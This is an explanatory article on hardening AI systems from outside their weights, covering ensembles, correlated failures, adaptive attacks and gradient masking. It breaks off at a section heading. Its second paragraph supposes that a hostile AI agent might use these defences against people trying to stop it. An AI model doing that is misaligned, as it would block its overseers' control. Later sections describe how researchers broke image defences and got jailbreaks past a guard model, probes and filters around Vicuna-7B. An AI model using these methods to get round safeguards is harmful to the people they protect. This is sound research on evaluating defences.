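# Hardening AI systems from the outside: ensembles, randomization, monitoring and input filtering against adaptive attackers

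## The case for robustness outside the weights, and how it is tested

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep giving correct or safe answers when an attacker chooses inputs to make it fail. Most systems have little of it. A model can do very well on ordinary data and still fail on these inputs, which are called adversarial inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists vulnerable systems ranging from image classifiers and language models to robot controllers and superhuman Go programs.

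Defenders can change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds, so that the model itself resists attack. Or they can leave the weights alone and add protection around the trained model, such as other models that vote with it, a random choice somewhere in the processing, a filter on its inputs, or limits on what it may do once somebody has fooled it. This second approach is called system-level defence. It looks cheaper, and anyone who can run a model and write some code around it can try it. That includes AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs), even hostile ones. People who wanted to stop a hostile agent might try to trick it with adversarial inputs, so the agent would have as much use for these defences as any other defender.

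### What an adversarial input looks like

In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so people see no difference. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Such attacks can also work on printed images. OpenAI describes a printed picture of a washer that a classifier labelled a safe when it was photographed with a smartphone.

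Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect of such small changes to plain addition. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. For the same ε and m, an attacker can move the sum a thousand times as far with an image of 150,000 colour values as with one of 150. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

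Neural networks behave enough like a weighted sum for the same trick to work. The attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. The panda pattern is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error that training is meant to reduce. Stronger attacks take many small steps like this and recompute the gradient after each one.

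Examples from text are less clear-cut. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that could be added after any mathematics problem to make a model answer wrongly. They settled on three: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question hinting at a wrong number. DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, got 1.5% of the test problems wrong by chance. With the sentences added, it got 4.5% wrong, counting a problem as wrong if any of the three led to an error. Some of that rise may come from having three tries at each problem, though a real attacker has that advantage too. The fact about cats had no effect on R1 on its own.

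Rajeev and colleagues searched for the sentences on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper and weaker model, because R1 was slow and expensive to attack. Of 574 altered problems that fooled V3, about 114 also fooled R1. Only 60% of the altered problems they checked had kept their original meaning, so the true figure is lower. Researchers use the term transfer for the tendency of an adversarial input made for one model to fool another. Transfer lets an attacker practise on a model that the defender does not control.

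Researchers have defined "adversarial example" both narrowly and broadly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrow definition common in image research, in which the altered image must lie within a small measured distance of an ordinary one and the model must misclassify it. Goodfellow (2018) prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. Research on language models requires the broader definition because, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out, researchers who attack these models almost always allow any text at all. Such attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user's prompt gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material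 that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to redirect it.

### Protection in the weights and its price

The main way to put robustness into the weights is adversarial training, which attacks the model while it learns and teaches it the right answers to the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on ordinary images and the error on freshly attacked ones. This training cut their handwritten-digit network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

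Aleksander Madry and colleagues later made the attack used in training much stronger. They train the weights θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y), where no element of the change δ may exceed ε in size. Each training step searches for the worst change to each image within that limit, then adjusts the weights to cope with it. This search adds a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one measure of distance gives only limited robustness under other measures.

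Researchers report two numbers for any such model: clean accuracy, measured on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy, measured when an attacker may alter each input within set limits. Raising robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy. The FAR.AI essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, calls this loss a "robustness tax", and the term can also cover any other performance, computation or usefulness a defender gives up for robustness. The tax is not universal, since adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. But a mathematical argument supports the trade-off in a simplified setting, as does a good deal of experience with harder images. The tax is the reason to look for a way to gain robustness while giving up less. Defences outside the weights may carry the tax too, since two of the essay's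 own examples, DensePure and DiffPure, clean the image before a classifier sees it.

### The argument for cheap protection

The case for buying robustness around the model comes down to six premises.

1. Different parts fail on different inputs. If each of three models falls for one attack in ten, and their failures have nothing to do with one another, all three fall together for one attack in a thousand.
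2. Attackers cannot prepare for random choices. A system that draws afresh, at each use, how it crops an image or which of its models answers gives the attacker nothing fixed to rehearse against.
3. A system can remove hostile content without losing what matters. The panda pattern is so faint that a slight blur might destroy it and leave the panda.
4. A system can recognise hostile inputs. It then has no need to answer them correctly, because it can refuse them.
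5. An agent can catch its own errors. People who add up a bill wrongly often notice when they check it, and an agent could reread its work, remember earlier tricks or simply think for longer.
6. All this costs less than robust weights.

Any one of the five mechanisms would be enough if it worked well, and a defender can combine them. Whichever ones the defender uses, the premise that they cost less than robust weights has to hold, because otherwise the defender might as well make the weights robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported some evidence against the premise that models fail in different ways. They found that models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial input.

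Each mechanism could plausibly work against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but most of the disagreement is about whether it works against one who does.

### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to rerun attacks that worked before. This is a static test, meaning one that uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim.

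Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed how misleading a low attack success rate can be. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks succeeded 100% of the time on networks with and without the defence, so the 0.5% had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

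In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. Surviving a known attack is therefore only a sanity check. The informative test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack for it. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must start after the defender has finished. If the defender then patches the hole, the attacker gets another turn against the patched version.

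They also recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on fifty of a hundred images, and another fools it on the other fifty. Reported separately, each attack has a 50% success rate, but a real attacker would try both and fool the model on all hundred images.

Evaluations of language model defences largely returned to the older habit of not adapting attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many developers tested their defences on published lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on earlier models. Others ran general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing worse than that of image research ten years before. When they attacked twelve such defences adaptively, most failed over 90% of the time.

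### What the attacker may know

Results depend heavily on what the attacker can see. White-box attackers see the model's weights and internals, so they can compute gradients directly, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker gets the model's numerical scores for each possible answer or only the final answer. Scores help a good deal because an attacker can see them move before the answer changes.

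Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design of the system, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Nasr and colleagues justify it on scientific grounds, because a test should measure the strength of the defence, and a test with an ignorant attacker partly measures the attacker's ignorance. The assumption is also practical, since secrecy about a design tends not to last and protects less than one would hope while it does. FAR.AI's researchers advise against relying on secrecy because many attacks have succeeded without access to a model's internals. Rajeev and colleagues also attacked R1 without using its internals. They found their sentences by questioning V3 and then tried them on R1.

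The rule still allows some secrets. A cipher is secure even if everybody knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and the owner can change the key. Athalye and colleagues treat random defences the same way. Their attacker knows the weights, the defence and the range of random choices it draws from, but not which choice will come next. White-box tests can therefore still evaluate the premise about randomness fairly.

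Weak tests also tend to limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on computation, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a system takes more computing power than any technology can deliver. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

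White-box tests give the attacker more access than most real attackers have. An outsider attacking a company's chatbot doesn't have the weights and may lose the account after a few suspicious requests, so a defence that fails a white-box test may still stop many people. But its developer should claim only that it works against attackers without that access, and the claim holds only while the system's details stay secret.

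### How a defence can hide its errors

Some defences pass even white-box tests without being robust. Most attacks on image classifiers search for a wrong answer in small steps. The attacker cannot tell in advance which altered image will fool the model, so they use the gradient to find a small change that lowers the model's score for the right answer, make that change, and repeat until the model answers wrongly.

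Some defenses flatten the model's loss surface into steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, even though the adversarial inputs it was searching for still exist.

A defence masks gradients when it hides the signal that attacks use to search, so the model looks robust while its errors remain. Attackers can get around this in several ways. If the defence makes the loss change in small steps, they can compare the loss at inputs far enough apart that the steps no longer matter, or use gradients from the model as it was before the defence was added. If the defence adds randomness, they can average several gradient measurements at the same input.

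One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes the network's output change in sudden jumps. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch different units on. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the result, they found plateaus with sudden drops between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% with an attack that averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. The same type of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed most of the robustness that training could provide. This is probably because the attack used during training also got stuck on the plateaus, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

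Athalye and colleagues list several checks for gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads the attacker. A black-box attacker should never beat a white-box attacker, who has all the same information and more. A single large step should not work better than many small ones. Widening the limit on changes to the image should bring more successes, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed, since they can replace the image altogether. Random guessing should not find errors that the gradient search missed. A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak, but they are easy to run.

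### The studies that set the standard

Athalye and colleagues tested these ideas on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Of the thirteen defence papers accepted that year, nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine, changing inputs by no more than each paper said its defence could withstand. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of those seven, reducing their robust accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and partly defeated the other.

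PixelDefend used a model of what natural images look like to clean each picture before classification. Its designers thought it impractical to attack the cleaner and classifier together, because the gradient faded away as it passed back through the cleaning step. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaner as normal, but when computing the gradient they treated the cleaner as if it left the picture unchanged. This approximation was close enough to cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

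Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers tested it with an attack prepared for a handful of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They considered it computationally impossible to prepare an attack for many more patterns. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws of the patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

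Defense-GAN, which also cleans images with a model of natural ones, was the one defense that partly withstood attack. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits, an easy task. In principle the approach offered no protection, because even a perfect cleaner would leave some adversarial images unchanged. But the actual cleaner's imperfections interfered with the attack.

The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. Their claims were modest. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. But both had changed the model's weights, while most of the broken defences had added something around a trained model. This is some evidence against the argument from the six premises, although nine papers from one conference cannot settle it, and the count left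 out the defences that came with proofs.

After 2018, designers of defences tried to follow the advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that came with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the tests had become good enough, they picked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea, and reported on all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about where it might be weak, and built an attack based on those guesses.

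Robust accuracy dropped substantially below the published figure for all thirteen defences. Most were no more robust than an undefended model, though a few kept some robustness. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results when Tramèr and colleagues contacted them.

Nearly all thirteen defences had come with some adaptive test, but those tests failed for several reasons. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had built complicated attacks with several goals that are hard to pursue together, and sometimes the attack maximized a quantity that could rise without bringing the model closer to a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with simpler attacks. They looked for the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on and attacked those with ordinary gradient steps, adding complexity only when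 that failed. They also concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the hand-made attacks broke completely.

This makes the evidence lopsided. As Athalye and colleagues observe, an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. One successful attack is enough to show for good that a defence is broken, but the strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

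Passing an attack test is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image model. On images, automated searches take little computing power and find the worst inputs better than people do, so a competent test comes close to the worst case. On language models, Nasr and colleagues report, skilled people still routinely beat the automated attacks, and skilled people are expensive. Rando and colleagues add that success is harder to score, because deciding whether text is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a classifier called a panda a gibbon. Evaluators often leave that judgement to another language model, which the same attack may fool. In 2025 they considered even the simple problem of small changes to images "largely unsolved". They also record a dissenting view, that a complicated system of defences which merely makes attacks improbable may be secure enough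 in practice. That could be right where each attempt has a downside for the attacker, or where a single success does little damage, but it is much harder to believe where the attacker can practise in private on a copy.

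## Ensembles: whether different models fail on different inputs

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and uses a rule to turn their outputs into one answer. As a defence, it relies on the premise that different models fail on different inputs.

How many members the attacker must fool depends on the rule for combining their answers. Averaging adds up the probabilities that the members give to each answer, so one very confident member can outweigh two less confident ones. Majority voting counts only each member's top choice, so the attacker must fool two members out of three. The strictest rule accepts an answer only when every member agrees, and otherwise rejects the input. In the earlier example of three unrelated models that are each fooled by one attack in ten, 28 attacks in a thousand fool at least two models, and one in a thousand fools all three.

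An ensemble that rejects an input whenever any member objects rejects more harmless inputs. If each of three members wrongly objects to 5% of them, again independently, the ensemble rejects 14%. Buffer Zones, an image defence of this type, gives each of its classifiers a different secret transformation of the image and rejects the image unless they all agree. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the designers of Buffer Zones acknowledged a large drop in clean accuracy. Safeguards around language models usually work the same way, since any one of several filters can block a prompt.

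### What correlated failures cost

Suppose one layer of defence lets through a share p₁ of attacks and another lets through a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the layers always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that gets past both:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

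If each layer lets through 10% of attacks, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If the layers' failures are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With ρ = 0.6, 6.4% do, and with ρ = 1, 10% do, so the second layer adds nothing. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share, from 1% to 1.9%.

The formula is exact only if both layers receive the same input. Many real systems run their layers in sequence, so a layer that rewrites a prompt changes the next layer's input.

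One general reason to expect ρ to be above zero is that some inputs are hard for any system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this explanation, which the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each of two programs fails on 55% of the hard inputs and 5% of the rest. Each program then fails on 10% of inputs overall. Even if the programs fail independently on any given input, both fail on 3.25% of inputs, because both fail more often on the hard ones. Multiplying their overall failure rates would have predicted 1%.

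The classic evidence comes from ordinary software, where engineers had proposed having separate teams write the same critical program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

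Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem, such as the treatment of boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

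AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a lot, as a single program failed 387 times on average, a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and 68% of possible trios never failed.

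Both experiments drew their test cases at random, which is a fair model of accidents but not of attacks. If two programs fail together on one input in a million, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker who can find that input can use it every time. The risk from attackers therefore depends on whether any input they can supply causes a shared failure, and on how hard that input is to find.

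### Finding one input that fools every member

An attack transfers when an input that fools one neural network also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same weighted sum of their inputs. If two models have similar weights, a pattern that pushes one towards a wrong answer pushes the other the same way. A different design or random starting point may do little to prevent this, because the task and the data make the weights similar.

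*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ensembles that pick a member at random for each input. A standard gradient attack that ignored the random choice was still extremely effective, because the members shared an architecture and the attack found images that fooled all of them. Ensembles with more varied members resisted this attack, but the automated tool AutoAttack remained effective against them.

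Attackers with white-box access don't have to rely on transfer, because they can search for an input that fools every member at once. They add up the members' errors and follow the gradient of the total. In one version, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

where x is the original image, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, Fⱼ is the jth member and J measures how far that member is from answering t. The first part keeps the change small, and the constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to fooling the members. Adding a member adds one more term to the sum.

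This search often succeeds, probably because the attacker can adjust so many values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, while each new member imposes only one more requirement. Adding a member helps a lot only if its requirement conflicts with the others, so that the changes that fool one member make another harder to fool.

### Feature squeezing, specialists and combined detectors

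He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They attacked three ensembles of image defences with full knowledge of how each worked. They mainly measured distortion, or how much they had to change an image before it got past the ensemble. They calculated it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

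Feature squeezing compares a classifier's answers on an image and on two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. In the other, each pixel is the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system rejects the image if the three answers differ too much. The two simplifications suit an ensemble because each removes changes that the other can miss. The detector was reportedly right 99.74% of the time in a static test.

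He and colleagues got past the full detector with every image they tried. On handwritten digits, the distortion needed rose from 1.38 with no defence to 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full detector, while smoothing alone gave no protection. On small colour photographs, it rose from 0.21 to 0.95 with colour reduction alone, but only to 0.60 with the full detector. This is odd, because an image that passes the full detector must almost always fool the classifier after colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone was therefore probably not the best one available. The classifier's answers were also more consistent across the three versions of an adversarial photograph than across those of an unaltered one.

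The ensemble of specialists adds narrower classifiers to an ordinary one. For each class of image, one specialist learns to distinguish the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another learns the remaining classes. If the ordinary classifier and all the relevant specialists agree, the system averages their answers. Otherwise, it averages every member's answer, which should lower the confidence enough to mark the image as suspicious. The designers assumed that an attacker could not fool the ordinary classifier and all the relevant specialists at once.

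He and colleagues did so for every handwritten digit in their sample, using the summed search described above. They required each altered digit to get a wrong label of their choosing with more confidence than the system had on ordinary digits. This took an average distortion of 3.87, 6% more than the 3.65 needed for a single classifier.

Both of these systems had parts that their designers meant to work together. The third ensemble combined three detectors from separate research groups and rejected an image if any one of them objected:

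- Gong and colleagues' detector is a classifier trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones.
- Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same job using the main network's internal activity instead of the image.
- Feinman and colleagues' detector measures how unusual the activity in the network's last hidden layer is.

He and colleagues beat all three detectors with a search that, at each step, lowered the score of whichever one most strongly flagged the image. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, an increase of about 60%. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.18 would still change each colour value by less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record.

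He and colleagues also built adversarial images against each detector separately and tried them on the other two.

| Detector the attack was built against | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They offer this transfer as one reason why the ensemble added so little, but it can't be the whole reason. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the images built to beat the other, so they often failed on different inputs. The joint search removed most of the protection this gave, so a low transfer rate between members is weak evidence that an ensemble is robust.

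### Training members to disagree

If models fail on the same inputs by default, a designer can try to train them to fail on different ones. This training changes the members' weights, so it is only partly a system-level defence, but it tests whether diversity can make an ensemble robust when its members are not. Tramèr and colleagues included three such ensembles among the thirteen defences they evaluated, choosing what seemed to be the strongest of the type.

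One ensemble used error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Each class of image gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and a separate network learns to predict each digit. The system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. Each network therefore learns a different yes-or-no task, and the designers hoped this would stop adversarial inputs that fool one network from fooling the others.

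They reported 57% robust accuracy on small colour photographs when an attacker could change each value by about 3% of its range, and nearly 40% when the attacker could change each value by half its range. The second result should have raised suspicion, because changes that large can turn every photograph into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than chance on identical images. The attack must have missed errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code passed the networks' outputs through a numerically unstable series of steps, which masked the gradients. They attacked a version without those steps, tried each wrong label in turn from several starting points, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

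Another defence trained the models in its ensemble to give different probabilities to the wrong answers while still agreeing on the right one. Its reported accuracy was 48% when an attacker could change each pixel value by 1% of its range, but the attacks in that test took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of the steps, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% when they used 250 steps, and to 7% when they also made three attempts per image. Finally, they used an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The training had made the models' outputs differ more, but it had not made any single model harder to fool.

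The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that store and process numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran an ordinary gradient attack on the average, which reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. The attack tried to fool all three networks when fooling two would have been enough, so it was not ideal.

These were white-box attacks, so the ensembles might still have protected a system whose weights were secret. Mahmood and colleagues tested this for nine defences, including the error-correcting codes, the disagreement training and Buffer Zones. Their strongest attacker queried the defended system on its own training images, trained a substitute model to imitate the answers, and crafted adversarial images against the substitute that might also fool the original. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy on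 adversarial images by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence. Some may still be worth using, but the improvement is much smaller than the original papers claimed.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a kind of ensemble that needs less computation, in which the members are parts of a single network. The defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise and feeds them all into the network. It then takes a prediction from each of several of the network's layers and combines these predictions.

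The combining rule, CrossMax, makes it hard for a few layers to dominate. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores across the layers so that the highest of those is also zero. Finally, it ranks the classes by their third-highest score across the layers, so high scores from only one or two layers are not enough to put a class first.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. They used no adversarial training, kept clean accuracy high and ran the network only once per image. They also had evidence against gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", the result had cat-like features, as it does with many robust models.

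In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its public code. Under AutoAttack, the tool the designers had used, the network kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. But a plot of the network's error around an image showed many spikes, which came from the random noise and would trap a simple gradient search. Zhang and colleagues also altered a version of the network so that every image had an adversarial image nearby, and the designers' attack found only 60% of these adversarial images.

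They then built a better attack from existing techniques, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in stages:

- An ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps left 54%.
- Building the images against a copy that took a plain average instead of using CrossMax, then transferring them to the real defence, left 33%.
- Averaging the gradient over many draws of the random noise left 28%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different measure of error left 11%.

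On CIFAR-100 the final figure was 14%. CrossMax had contributed little real robustness and had mostly hidden the gradient.

The first version of this re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes to an image of up to ten times the permitted size, which exaggerated how badly the defence failed. Fort found the bug, and the percentages above are from the corrected version. They are based on 100 test images and the publicly available training code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported higher robustness for larger models with adversarial training, but did not release those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them.

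### Seven safeguards around a language model

Developers of language models often stack safeguards on the assumption that what one misses another will catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. The stack consisted of:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless
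- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- two filters that look for unusual text
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a wrapper that answers several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

They attacked the safeguards with 100 harmful requests and separated three quantities that earlier work had tended to confuse. The first is whether the same requests get past two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is the quantity in the formula above. The third is how often an attacker gets past the complete stack. None of these can be used in place of another. For example, an attacker might get the same request past two safeguards with two different prompts, each of which the other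 safeguard would have blocked.

As a baseline for the separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards. The runs agreed about which requests succeeded with an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards other than the guard model had correlations of between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than chance could explain, so these figures don't show that the safeguards have the same blind spots. Most of the overlap came from the requests, since allowing for how easily each one worked on the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies here in reverse, because some requests are easy for an attacker whichever safeguard is in place.

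They then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven returned the unprotected model's answer nearly every time. Two of these four never blocked a prompt, so the correlation between their failures was 1. A designer who saw only that number might mistake two inactive safeguards for two that share a weakness.

The guard model was by far the most effective safeguard. The main attack, which assembled prompts from a fixed set of sentences, succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against the guard. The voting wrapper reduced success to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

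Another attack used a language model to rewrite each request until the guard classified it as harmless. It succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the main attack. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard hardly weakened it. The instruction to refuse, which was useless against the main attack, cut this one's success rate to 7%, though a longer search might have raised that figure. Still, a developer who tested with only one of the attacks would have kept only the safeguard that worked against it.

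The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 prompts from the main attack, because the search had moved every one of them into the range that the probe classified as harmless. This shows that a good score can mislead. When given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the harmful one as more suspicious 93% of the time. At its working threshold, it also blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form.

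The complete stack also did worse than tests of its parts implied. Because the guard hid the effect of the other six safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked those six without it. Attacks on the six combined succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 47% expected if they had succeeded only on requests that beat every safeguard separately. This was still better than the 65% for the best of the six alone, but none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

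False refusals followed the same pattern. The model alone refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards together accounted for refusals on 60% of the prompts, so the predicted rate for the full stack was 60%. The stack actually refused 83%, including 23 prompts out of 100 that the system had not refused with any single safeguard. Some safeguards changed the prompt or its context, and combining them produced refusals that none would have produced alone. The harmless prompts were designed as counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, but anyone who tests safeguards separately and adds up the results could underestimate false refusals in the same way.

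On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, again more than the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. Both models are small and old, and the experiments covered only single prompts, so the results don't establish how much the safeguards around today's strongest models overlap. Still, they are a reason to test a whole stack together, with more than one kind of attack, before trusting it.

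### When a second layer still helps

Correlated failures reduce the value of a second layer, but it still helps if it stops any attacks that the first lets through. If the first layer lets through a share p₁ of all attacks, and the second lets through a share q of those, then the second layer blocks an additional p₁ × (1 − q) of all attacks. In the earlier example, two layers that each let through 10% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.6, together let through 6.4%, so the second layer blocks over a third of what gets past the first.

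How much that helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, an attacker facing one layer needs 7 attempts for a better than even chance of getting through. Adding the correlated layer raises this to 11, while adding a fully independent layer would raise it to 69. Four extra attempts will hardly delay an attacker who can practise in private.

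In principle, designers can make models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. As Ghanem explains, the reliability researchers Littlewood and Miller showed that forcing versions of a system to use different methods can make one strong where another is weak. Their failures are then negatively correlated. If two layers each admit 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of about −0.11, no attack would get past both.

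Models from different companies may still fail on the same inputs. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. For software security, Ghanem is more hopeful about adding other kinds of tools, such as rule-based program analysers or mathematical proofs, which need not miss the same faults as a language model within the range they cover. Among Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, the guard model and the instruction to refuse are the best candidates for a pair that fails on different inputs, since each was strong against the attack that beat the other. An adaptive attacker would then search for a prompt that beats both.

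## Randomized defences: whether unpredictability stops an attacker

An ordinary ensemble runs all its members on every input, so an attacker can search for one input that fools them together. A randomized defence makes a new random choice each time it runs, such as which model to use from a set, how far to rotate an image or what noise to add. The attacker may know everything about the system except the next choice, and defenders hope this leaves no fixed target to prepare for.

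### The game-theoretic case

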